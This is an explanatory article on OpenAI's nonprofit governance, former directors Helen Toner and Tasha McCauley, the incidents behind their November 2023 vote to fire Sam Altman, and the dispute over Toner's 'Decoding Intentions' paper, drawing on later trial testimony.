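# Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley: OpenAI's effective-altruism-linked directors, the November 2023 firing of Sam Altman, and after

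## Who were Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and what power did OpenAI's board have?

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley are former directors of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 they and two other directors, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, removed Sam Altman as chief executive. In a public statement quoted in DW's *Sam Altman* (2023), the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Investors pressed for Altman's return, Microsoft offered him a job, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. By 22 November Altman was set to return, and Fortune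 (2023) reported that the new board would consist of Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter's board; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman was formally reinstated on 29 November (Metz, 2023, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*).

### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware charity. Its certificate of incorporation, included in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI filed with California's attorney general, gives its purpose as funding, developing and distributing AI technology for the public benefit, and rules out private gain. By 2019 its leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and they knew of no legal form that would let them raise the money and keep the mission. So they created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP,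 which took over most of the staff.

OpenAI (2019) explained that investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above the cap went to the charity. For the first round of investors the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

Control stayed with the nonprofit board. The company's first legal duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a set of principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can) in a way that benefits everyone. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. The successor company's operating agreement used similar terms. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's later restructuring plans,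 quotes a clause giving the duty to the mission and the Charter "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

OpenAI also tried to keep directors' financial interests from influencing their decisions. Under the 2019 rules, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Just after the firing, Fortune (2023) reported a stricter rule, that no director could hold a stake at all. The 2019 wording is OpenAI's own, so it is more reliable, at least for how the structure began.

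By 2023 there were several layers between the charity and the product. The charity controlled a management company, which in turn controlled the operating company. Employees and most investors held their interests through a separate holding company, and Microsoft, which invested $10 billion that year, owned a minority stake in the operating company directly. Microsoft had no seat on the board. A backer of that size would normally ask for one and get it, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. (OpenAI has since rearranged all of this, in the recapitalisation that Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced.)

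In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can replace them. A charity has no shareholders, but its directors still have legal duties. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm that examined the episode, described a duty of care, which requires directors to inform themselves of the material facts before making a decision, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Delaware law applies both duties to nonprofit directors in much the same way as to commercial ones, but nonprofit directors are supposed to serve a different purpose. Foley & Lardner thought that OpenAI's layered structure and strong mission statements may have complicated the duty of loyalty when the board decided whether to fire Altman.

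David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, described the general rule to a jury in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. A nonprofit's board oversees the people who manage the organisation, Schizer testified, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. One of the board's most important jobs is to choose and assess the chief executive, and it may properly dismiss one who it concludes is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, which is a reason for caution about the testimony on OpenAI's particular conduct. The general rule is much less open to dispute, and Altman had said something close to it in public. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," Altman told Bloomberg in June 2023, in a remark that WIRED (2023) recalled after the firing.

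Investors had no vote, but they could still put pressure on the directors. According to another article in Fortune (2023), they could complain in public or in private, or pull future funding if the terms of their deals allowed it, and Microsoft could withhold the computing power on which OpenAI's products ran.

### Seats, votes and written consents

The charity's directors chose one another. Under bylaws that took effect in January 2016, the directors were automatically the charity's only "members", the nearest thing a nonprofit has to shareholders. Only members could elect or remove directors or amend the bylaws. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* described the board as answerable only to itself. That is almost right, but California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, and OpenAI had registered there.

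The same people were both members and directors, and different rules applied to each role. As members, they could remove any director, with or without cause. They could do this without a meeting or advance notice if a majority signed a written consent. As directors, they could remove any officer, including the chief executive, also with or without cause. But a special board meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director by telephone or electronic message, and acting without a meeting required written consent from all the directors.

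Altman was a director as well as the chief executive, so four directors who wanted to dismiss him without warning could not simply hold a secret board meeting. The bylaws did allow them to do it in two steps. Acting as members, four of the six could sign a consent removing Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, the chairman, from the board. The four who remained would then be the whole board and could unanimously dismiss the chief executive in writing. This sequence is inferred from the bylaws, but it fits what is known of the day. Brockman later wrote that he had not known about the meeting beforehand, and the announcement, reproduced in TelecomTV's *OpenAI announces leadership transition*, listed only the other four as directors.

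The 2016 text may no longer have applied in full. It allowed at most seven directors, but OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so the members had presumably amended it by then. They may have changed other provisions too. The Economist still relied on the 2016 version when it explained the board's powers after the firing.

The number of votes needed depended on the size of the board, which had shrunk. The board had nine directors in late 2021, and three of them left during 2023.

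| Director | Position | On the board by | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI chief executive | 2016 | Removed |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI president, board chairman | 2017 | Removed from the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI chief scientist | March 2019 | Voted for the firing |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | March 2019 | Voted for the firing |
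| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | November 2018 | Voted for the firing |
| Helen Toner | AI-policy researcher | September 2021 | Voted for the firing |
| Reid Hoffman | Venture capitalist | March 2019 | Had left |
| Shivon Zilis | Venture capitalist | March 2019 | Had left |
| Will Hurd | Former Republican congressman | May 2021 | Had left |

When the board had nine directors, a majority was five, so the six who worked outside OpenAI could have removed Altman without any executive's vote. Once it had shrunk to six, a majority was four and only three directors were outsiders. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner therefore needed one of the company's executives to join them, and Sutskever did. If Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had all stayed, those four would have had to persuade one of the three to cast a fifth vote.

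Toner and McCauley had one vote each, which was not enough to pass a motion on their own. But any two directors could call a special meeting, so they could have forced a discussion of Altman's conduct at any time by giving every director, including Altman, two days' notice.

The vacancies had several causes. The BBC noted that departing directors had often cited conflicts of interest. Zilis was a close contact of Musk, who had left the board in 2018 and by 2023 was preparing a rival AI company. Zilis told a friend that Musk's effort had made it necessary to resign, according to text messages that came out at the Musk trial and were covered in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

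### The two directors before 2023

McCauley joined the board first, in November 2018, four months before OpenAI announced the capped-profit company. Accounts of her career before that are brief. The board's 2023 statement called her a technology entrepreneur, coverage of her 2026 testimony adds that she was an AI educator, and an opinion article, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, describes her as a robotics engineer. It is less clear who recruited her or what skill OpenAI wanted from her. OpenAI's 2019 post lists her among five non-employee directors but doesn't explain why she was on the board.

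Her own view of the job is better documented, because Musk's lawyers played parts of her video deposition to the jury. She said she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined, and had thought of OpenAI as an organisation built around its mission and designed to withstand pressure from investors. She was recalling this more than seven years later, after helping to dismiss the chief executive, but her account matches how OpenAI described itself in 2019.

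Toner was born in Melbourne in 1992 and earned a degree in chemical engineering there in 2014. She then worked in the United States for GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI strategy. In 2018 she spent nine months in Beijing, learning Chinese and studying AI and defence as an affiliate of a research centre at Oxford. In January 2019 she became director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington that advises policymakers. She has since led CSET as interim executive director. She completed a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown in 2021.

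Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy and an OpenAI director since 2017, invited Toner to join the board, where she took his place. Directors seem to have usually been recruited through personal contacts. Zilis testified that Altman invited her, according to Local News Matters (2026). She dated her arrival to 2020, but OpenAI had already listed her in 2019.

When OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment that September, Altman praised her "understanding of the global AI landscape with an emphasis on safety", and Brockman valued her thinking about the long-term risks and effects of AI. The announcement also mentioned her knowledge of China's AI industry and a recent CSET paper she co-wrote, which called for new ways to test AI models and for developers to share information about accidents. OpenAI therefore knew that its new director published research on AI safety for policymakers,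 and gave that work as a reason for choosing her. Four months earlier, OpenAI (2021) had appointed Hurd for his expertise in public policy, so the company was adding people who knew Washington.

Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Some of them give priority to reducing catastrophic risk from AI.

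Directors had a duty to know the material facts before they decided, but neither Toner nor McCauley worked at OpenAI, which limited what they could find out for themselves. The bylaws gave every director the right to examine the charity's books and records, and protected directors who relied in good faith on reports from the company's officers. But a new model, a safety test or a negotiation with an investor may leave little trace in the books until someone reports it. McCauley testified that the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. The board made a similar point when it announced the firing, saying that Altman's lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities".

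## What did the two directors object to before autumn 2023?

Toner and McCauley's complaints about Altman go back to late 2022, about a year before the firing. Most concern events at OpenAI that the directors who did not work there learned of by accident or were told about inaccurately. Much of the detail comes from depositions the two gave in 2025 for Musk's lawsuit. They testified under oath, but about events two or three years old and after a bitter public dispute. Some emails from the time have also become public, and Altman answered several of the accusations when he testified in May 2026.

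### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner says that nobody told the board beforehand, which in practice means the six of its nine directors who did not work at the company. She found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to The Verge's live coverage of the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She testified that this did not surprise her because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things", but it helped convince her that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". She gave the launch as one example of a wider habit of secrecy, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*.

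Zilis, then a director, supports this. She testified that the lack of notice was the first concern about Altman she raised inside OpenAI, and that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern". According to Lopatto, Peters and Field (2026), she also testified that the directors discussed it at a board meeting. If so, the complaint predates the firing. But Zilis is not a neutral witness. She has children with Musk, his lawyers represented her, and Robertson and colleagues noticed that her answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition.

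Taylor and Summers, who joined the board after the firing and so were not on it when ChatGPT launched in 2022, defended the company in 2024. Business Insider reported that they wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation. The product ran on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Their defence is about how important the launch looked, not whether anyone told the board.

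It is still a reasonable defence. Toner herself testified that the board had seen a demonstration of GPT-4, a much stronger model, in the summer of 2022. An executive who thought of ChatGPT as a new way to use an older model might not have thought to mention it. The omission looks worse now because ChatGPT became so successful, though a short email would have been enough to inform the board.

### Safety approvals for GPT-4

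A few weeks later, in December 2022, the board met to hear about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released to the public. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety panel, the Deployment Safety Board, whose job was to review models and features before release. Altman assured the directors that the panel had approved a number of features planned for GPT-4.

Toner asked for the documentation. There were three "somewhat controversial" features, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a biography of Altman. The panel had approved only one. Another let users fine-tune GPT-4, which means training it further on their own examples to make it better at a particular task. The third deployed the model as a personal assistant. Both unapproved features would have put GPT-4 to uses that tests of the basic model might not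 have covered.

McCauley confirmed in her deposition that Altman's statement about the three features was a factor in the firing. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) contains extracts from her testimony and Toner's.

This episode gives the clearest evidence that Altman told the board something false, because Toner compared a specific statement of his with the records. The records cannot establish whether he knew it was false. He might have misremembered, or assumed that pending approvals had come through. At the trial he said "I was not trying to deceive the board" and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News. This denies intent but doesn't rule out that he gave the board wrong information. He also said that he was not aware of some of the specific accusations against him.

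Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether a model was safe, and that the panel's methods became only "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The panel's approval would therefore not have proved that the features were safe. But OpenAI had few formal safety processes, and Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about them on several occasions. In her view, this made it practically impossible for the directors to know how well the processes worked.

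### The release in India

As McCauley was leaving the December meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of OpenAI's technology there without completing a required safety review. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the breach during the six-hour meeting, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's Firing* (2025), which summarises Hagey's account.

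People who worked at OpenAI have since confirmed the release, though they describe the product differently. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the company's policy and "AGI readiness" teams, testified that it was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had put into its Bing search engine. Others have called it an early version of ChatGPT. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the required review "just was kind of completely ignored".

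Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she was concerned about the example it set, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She said the company needed processes that people reliably followed, because later models would be more powerful. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi, a commentator who sides with the board, argues that records of the test's conversations became training data for later AI systems and may have affected them permanently. That is possible, but he offers no measurement of such an effect, and Campbell, whose assessment is more modest, worked on safety inside the company.

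Microsoft released the model early, and Altman is accused of leaving this out when he spent hours briefing the board on the same technology. How serious the omission was depends on what he knew in December. At least one employee already regarded the release as a breach and assumed that a director might have heard of it, so the news was evidently going around the company. If Altman knew, he withheld something that directors discussing safety approvals would obviously have wanted to know. Otherwise, OpenAI's internal reporting had failed, which would also have concerned the board. McCauley listed his failure to disclose the release among the reasons for the firing.

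### Two emails about priorities

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Jan Leike, who led the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), emailed members of the board. He wrote that the company "has been going off the rails on its mission". In his view, it put product and revenue first, research into making models more capable second, and alignment and safety third. He also worried that competitors such as Google were learning from OpenAI to release products faster and ignore safety problems.

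McCauley wrote her own email to the other directors, arguing that the board should be "increasing its level of scrutiny". Both messages are useful evidence because they predate the firing, when there was no decision to justify. They also show that people outside the board shared the concern. Carroll Wainwright, another OpenAI researcher, later described the safety lapses as part of a "continual slide toward emphasizing products over safety".

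But Leike was giving an opinion about priorities, not reporting a broken rule. He ran a research team that competed with product teams for money and computing power, and most people in that position would want their work to get higher priority. OpenAI also needed large sums to pursue its mission, and it could not raise them without products.

In mid-2023 OpenAI appeared to respond to the criticism. It announced a "superalignment" team under Leike and Sutskever, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it later said the real share was between 1% and 2%. OpenAI disputes this. If the four are right, Leike's ranking of the company's priorities was fairly accurate, and the promise misled outsiders, including directors.

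### The OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI announced a fund in 2021 to invest in young companies. The OpenAI Startup Fund had $175 million, and many people, including directors, assumed from its name that OpenAI owned it.

In the summer of 2023, founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund was structured and whether its interests conflicted with those of OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board, and possibly some executives, to find out, and in the exchange that followed the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. Toner gave this account under oath. TBPN Digest reports instead that a director overheard a remark about the fund at a dinner party, but Toner's account is probably more accurate because she received D'Angelo's email.

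Toner described two concerns the directors had. The first was that OpenAI was giving companies in the fund's portfolio its engineers' time and expertise, and the resulting profits might never reach OpenAI's investors. The second was Altman's status as an independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI. The board could not apply its voting rules on conflicts of interest without knowing who had a stake.

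Altman told the jury in 2026 that he had never received any money from the fund, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He said he had "temporarily" been its general partner, the party that controls an investment fund, because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity. Giving the position to any of the others would have had "adverse tax consequences", he said. He also said that he stays out of decisions on deals between companies in which he has an interest.

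Both accounts could be true, since Altman could have been the fund's legal owner without making anything from it. Toner was careful to say that he was "as I understand it, the owner", but she went further when she said he had a "financial stake", which his testimony contradicts. Altman explained the arrangement but not why he hadn't told the other directors about it. He had about two years to do so between the announcement and D'Angelo's dinner, and telling them would have been easy if the arrangement was temporary and harmless.

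Reports of the trial differ on how much the fund mattered. According to Field and Lopatto's (2026) summary of testimony in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Altman's lack of candour about the fund was the primary reason for the firing. But Toner testified that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" and not on any one incident. When a lawyer took McCauley through six incidents that contributed to the decision, the fund was not one of them. The lawyer chose the six, so the fund's absence doesn't prove that McCauley thought it unimportant, but it is hard to reconcile with the fund being the main cause.

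The directors did know about another of Altman's investments. Zilis testified that she was uneasy about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear-fusion company in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. Helion had no finished product, and the proposal "felt super out of left field". She told the board about her concerns. Altman's interest in Helion was larger than anything he is known to have gained from the Startup Fund, but Zilis could question the deal because she knew about his interest.

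### A private promise to resign

The outside directors also discovered that when Altman became chief executive, he had told Brockman and Sutskever he would step down if both of them ever asked him to.

All three men have confirmed this, but accounts differ on how it came about. In one, the other two let Altman have the title in exchange for the power to make him give it up. Altman disputes that, saying he took the job only because he was asked. Brockman says the promise was informal and "purely altruistic", that Altman offered it without prompting, and that he and Sutskever objected.

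The other directors were alarmed when they learned of the promise. It gave two of Altman's employees private leverage over him, and both were also directors who had to judge his performance. The rest of the board could not take that into account until they knew about it. The promise did not reduce the other directors' legal power to dismiss Altman, and it restrained him more than it restrained them. It was less serious than the false statement about safety approvals, and Altman may well have meant it as a safeguard.

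### The empty seats

The directors spent about a year arguing over who should join the board. The candidates included four AI-safety researchers (Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra), none of whom got a seat. Toner agreed with a lawyer's suggestion that Altman had been dragging his feet. She said that he "contributed to us significantly being deadlocked", and that he generally proposed people with "more of a commercial startup background". McCauley testified that the failure to add independent members and a safety expert "exacerbated our concerns".

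Altman had recommended Taylor, among others. McCauley had doubts about Taylor's impartiality, and she recalled, with some hesitation, that Taylor himself had brought up his long acquaintance with Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him. In TWiT's *Optimist's Gambit*, Hagey similarly describes the dispute as a year-long power struggle in which Altman often rejected candidates and proposed his friends.

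It was legitimate to want directors with business experience, since OpenAI was becoming a large company and few of its outside directors had run one. Sue Yoon, a former board member, said the directors who tried to confront Altman were "J.V. people who've never done anything", J.V. being the junior team at an American school. Altman had only one vote, so he could not block a candidate by himself. But once the board had shrunk to three executives and three outsiders, a single appointment could decide which group had a majority, and each had a reason to refuse the other's candidates. Thezvi, though no admirer of Altman, thinks he blundered by letting three allies leave without replacing them.

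In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down because his conflict of interest had grown too large. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product called Poe that gave users access to language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. Toner testified that the directors had recently agreed that a director could not be closely involved with a company that trained its own advanced models in competition with OpenAI. Quora only used other companies' models. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman said instead that D'Angelo's position as both customer and director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI.

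Toner then telephoned Altman and persuaded him to discuss the problem with D'Angelo before anyone talked about removing D'Angelo. She later came to believe that Altman had either never had the conversation or had used it only to complain that Poe offered models from Anthropic, a rival AI company. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse", because D'Angelo had become a more active director since seeing GPT-4. Her evidence was the emails and her own phone call. She did not witness whatever Altman said to D'Angelo, and she inferred the motive, though the change of reasons makes it more plausible.

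The other incident involved Hurd, who had left the board to run for president. Toner testified that Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Hurd's campaign while still expecting him to return as a director. She, McCauley and D'Angelo told him that this seemed very inappropriate. Toner saw the idea as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". A milder reading is that the board worked as it should, since Altman told his fellow directors about the plan in advance and dropped it when they objected.

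### Safety or candour?

None of these episodes caused a security crisis. Only the GPT-4 approvals, the release in India and Leike's email were about safety, and in the first two the directors objected mainly to what Altman had told them. Taylor and Summers later cited the WilmerHale review, a law firm's inquiry into the firing, for the conclusion that the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". That is compatible with Toner and McCauley's account. They said they could not count on Altman to tell them if a future model was dangerous, but did not claim that GPT-4 was about to hurt people.

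Schizer, the former law dean who testified for Musk, argued that a board should not accept a skipped safety review even if the model turns out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk's lawyers had asked him to assume the facts he was commenting on, but his point holds for any organisation that relies on inspections, because an inspection is only useful if people carry it out before they know the result.

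The false statement about approvals seems the most serious of the seven, because it concerned one of the few safety checks directors could ask about and Toner found the error herself. Next is the undisclosed ownership of the Startup Fund, which lasted about two years and affected whether Altman counted as independent, even if he made no money. The silence about the release in India could be as serious as either, but only if Altman knew about it. The ChatGPT launch and the promise to resign are much easier to explain innocently, and the argument over seats was partly an ordinary contest for control.

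Yoon thought that Altman was "not this Machiavellian villain" but someone who could come to believe his own sales pitches, even as their claims changed. That may be little comfort to a director. McCauley told the court that the board "did not have a high degree of confidence at all" in the information it was getting, and sincere mistakes would have caused her the same difficulty as deliberate ones.

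Toner and McCauley asked for documents, wrote emails and argued with Altman, but these episodes did not by themselves lead them to fire him. Toner says that process began with a later conversation, in which Sutskever raised with her serious concerns of his own.

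## What did Toner's policy paper say, and how did it become a fight over her seat?

In October 2023, when three of OpenAI's board seats were vacant, CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a policy paper Toner had written with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. One passage compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Altman complained to Toner, and executives discussed removing her from the board. On 17 November she and three other directors dismissed him. The New York Times reported the quarrel a few days later, when almost nobody outside the company knew why the board had acted. Futurism wrote that the quarrel seemed "to have been the main catalyst" for the dismissal.

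### What makes a promise believable

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner were writing for policymakers who need to know what other governments and companies intend to do with AI. Words alone are poor evidence of this, because a government that plans to use autonomous weapons recklessly can make the same promise to be careful as one that means it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political-science article, traces the general problem to private information. People cannot credibly reveal what they know if others can see that they have a reason to mislead, and this can lead to war between states.

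In its executive summary of *Decoding Intentions*, CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if the sender backs down or fails to deliver. That risk can make the message more believable. The paper describes four kinds of costly signals and applies them to AI.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
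| Tying hands | Later, if the sender breaks a public commitment | A company publicly promises to test its models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | A government or company builds expensive testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | In the future, over a period | A developer accepts continuing checks on its AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later actions can offset the cost | A company invests in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

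A public promise to test models is believable because breaking it would be embarrassing. A testing facility is persuasive because, although the money is spent whether or not any tests take place, a company that didn't intend to test would have had little reason to build it. Continuing checks cost the developer money every year. Research into more interpretable models is expensive at first, but a company that completes it may recover some of the money by selling a more reliable product.

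CSET's definition fits the public promise better than it fits the testing facility, because the building costs the same whether or not its owner later backs down. None of the four would be worth it for someone who was insincere.

"Decoding Intentions" also warned that signals can go wrong. When the US government promotes "democratic AI", designed around human rights and privacy, it may alienate partners who do not share those values, and it invites charges of hypocrisy. Companies may count costs differently from governments. A sender may also give off several signals at once, some unintended, and these may contradict one another. According to the paper, this had happened to OpenAI.

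### The passage on OpenAI and Anthropic

The paper has three case studies, which cover military AI and autonomy, governments' statements on democratic AI, and how companies develop and release large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic is in the third. Neither the executive summary nor the one-page handout, CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, names either company, so an official who read only those would not have known the paper discussed them.

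The paper introduced both companies as good examples, saying each had gone "beyond public statements" to show that it meant to develop AI responsibly. OpenAI had done so in March 2023 by releasing GPT-4 with a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and what the developer has done about them.

Toner and her co-authors wrote that researchers interested in GPT-4's risks had liked its system card, but that it had been less successful as a signal to everyone else that OpenAI was committed to safety. They blamed this unintended result on other things the company had done, above all the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be an inconspicuous "research preview", they wrote, and had built it on GPT-3.5, a model that many of its customers were already using. They presumed that OpenAI had not felt the need for such detailed safety testing because the model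 was already in use.

But the launch alarmed OpenAI's competitors. Some tried to speed up or bypass their own safety and ethics reviews, and Google created a "green lane" for faster approval. The authors found this "strikingly similar" to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. They added that critics of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also complained about copyright, the working conditions of data labellers, and "jailbreaks", which let users get past a model's safety controls.

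Anthropic sent its signal by holding back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a product of similar ability. Toner and her co-authors took this as evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT had apparently set off. They classed the revenue it gave up as an instalment cost, and wrote that the company's motive was to promote good norms in the industry, not to win a larger share of the market later.

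The paper treats OpenAI fairly on its own terms. The authors held that unintended signals count, so they had good reason to include ChatGPT even though OpenAI had not launched it to make a point about safety. They also gave the innocent explanation for the launch, much the same one that Taylor and Summers used in 2024 to defend the company against Toner. The weakest step is holding OpenAI responsible for what its competitors did, since Google's managers chose to shorten Google's reviews. But the authors claimed only that the launch had this effect, and OpenAI could expect people to notice that it had started a race after publicly worrying about one.

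"Decoding Intentions" was more generous to Anthropic. A delay persuades outsiders only if they know about it and believe the product was ready, and both are hard to check. The paper also stated Anthropic's motive as a fact, although it had set out to address the difficulty of judging motives from the outside. A reputation for caution can attract customers, staff and investors. If Anthropic expected that benefit, the delay was closer to a reducible cost, which is a weaker sign of sacrifice. OpenAI had also delayed a release. Its directors saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, and the public did not get it until the following March. OpenAI presumably needed some of that time to finish the product, but the same may have been true of Anthropic.

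### Altman's complaint

Altman met Toner to discuss the paper and afterwards described the conversation in an email to colleagues. The New York Times obtained the email, and The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* summarised the Times report. Altman wrote that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI. He did not feel that he and Toner were "on the same page on the damage of all this", and added that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight".

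Futurism described the FTC investigation as an inquiry into a breach of users' personal data, while the Times said it concerned the data OpenAI had used to build its technology. The Times had seen the email, so its description is probably closer to what Altman meant. It also makes his worry easier to understand, because the paper mentioned copyright complaints, which are about training data, and a regulator might have quoted a director's words on that subject against the company.

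Even so, the risk was probably small. The authors were repeating criticisms others had already made in public, and the FTC did not need a think-tank paper to find them. The published parts of the email do not identify any harm the paper had done. Altman's case depended on Toner being a director, because a few critical paragraphs by an ordinary researcher would hardly have deserved a reprimand.

Toner replied that it was an academic paper about how hard it is for the public to understand what countries and companies intend to do with AI. According to The New Yorker, she later apologised to the board for failing to anticipate how people might perceive the paper, a narrower concession than withdrawing it or admitting that it was wrong.

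Senior leaders at OpenAI then discussed whether to remove her. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the discussion took place on Slack, and that executives thought OpenAI's links to effective altruism were the real problem. A person involved in the conversations told the Times that Sutskever took part. He therefore heard the case against Toner directly, shortly before he voted the same way she did, but his participation does not prove that he wanted her removed.

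### What Altman is said to have told Sutskever

Altman also approached directors one at a time about replacing Toner. Charles Duhigg of The New Yorker reported that when they compared notes, some felt he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* points out that Duhigg's account relied on an unnamed person familiar with the events. That person accused Altman of playing directors off against one another "by lying about what other people thought", and said he had been doing such things for years.

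A more specific version came out at the trial. According to Robertson and colleagues' coverage of the evidence, Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner resign, and that director denied ever saying so. The director was McCauley. In the part of her deposition that Heath published, a lawyer asked whether Altman's "misrepresentation about you allegedly saying Ms. Toner should obviously leave the board" was one of the incidents behind the firing, and she answered "Yes."

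McCauley is the best witness, apart from Altman, to what she had said. She is a weaker witness to what Altman told Sutskever, because she was not part of that conversation and must have learned of it from someone who was. Her published answer is also a single word, and "misrepresentation" was the lawyer's term. Still, the sworn testimony agrees with what reporters heard in late 2023, long before the trial. That agreement gives the testimony some support, but less than it would if the reporters' sources were clearly different people from the witnesses.

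A person familiar with Altman's thinking told The New Yorker that Altman admitted to having been "ham-fisted" in trying to get a director removed, but denied trying to manipulate the board. So the attempt to remove Toner is hardly in dispute, and the disagreement is about whether he was honest with the other directors while he made it.

Under oath in May 2026, Altman answered broader questions about his honesty. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had misled people in business, he replied "I do not think so", DW reported. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he said "I believe so", and when Molo said that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. These answers amount to a general denial of dishonesty but do not explain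 what he told Sutskever about McCauley.

He had no chance to explain it before the firing either. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned Toner about how the board reached its decision, it emerged that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side. McCauley might have criticized the paper, or the trouble it was causing, and Altman might have innocently heard more than she meant, especially if he was in a hurry to solve the problem. But if the lawyer's phrase "should obviously leave" is close to what Altman said, a misunderstanding is harder to believe, because that is a strong claim to take from a vague remark.

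McCauley's opinion mattered because removing Toner would take four of the board's six votes. Altman and Brockman made two and Sutskever might have been a third, so they would still have needed McCauley or D'Angelo. Anyone who told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to go was therefore implying that there were probably enough votes to remove her. Toner might also have resigned without a vote if she had believed that most of her colleagues wanted her to.

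In a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who follows AI closely, argued that Altman was using "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read" as a pretext to remove Toner and gain control of the board. Without her, the board would have had five members, and three would have been a majority. If Sutskever stayed loyal, Altman's group could have appointed her successor, filled the other empty seats with people who agreed with him, and kept control from then on.

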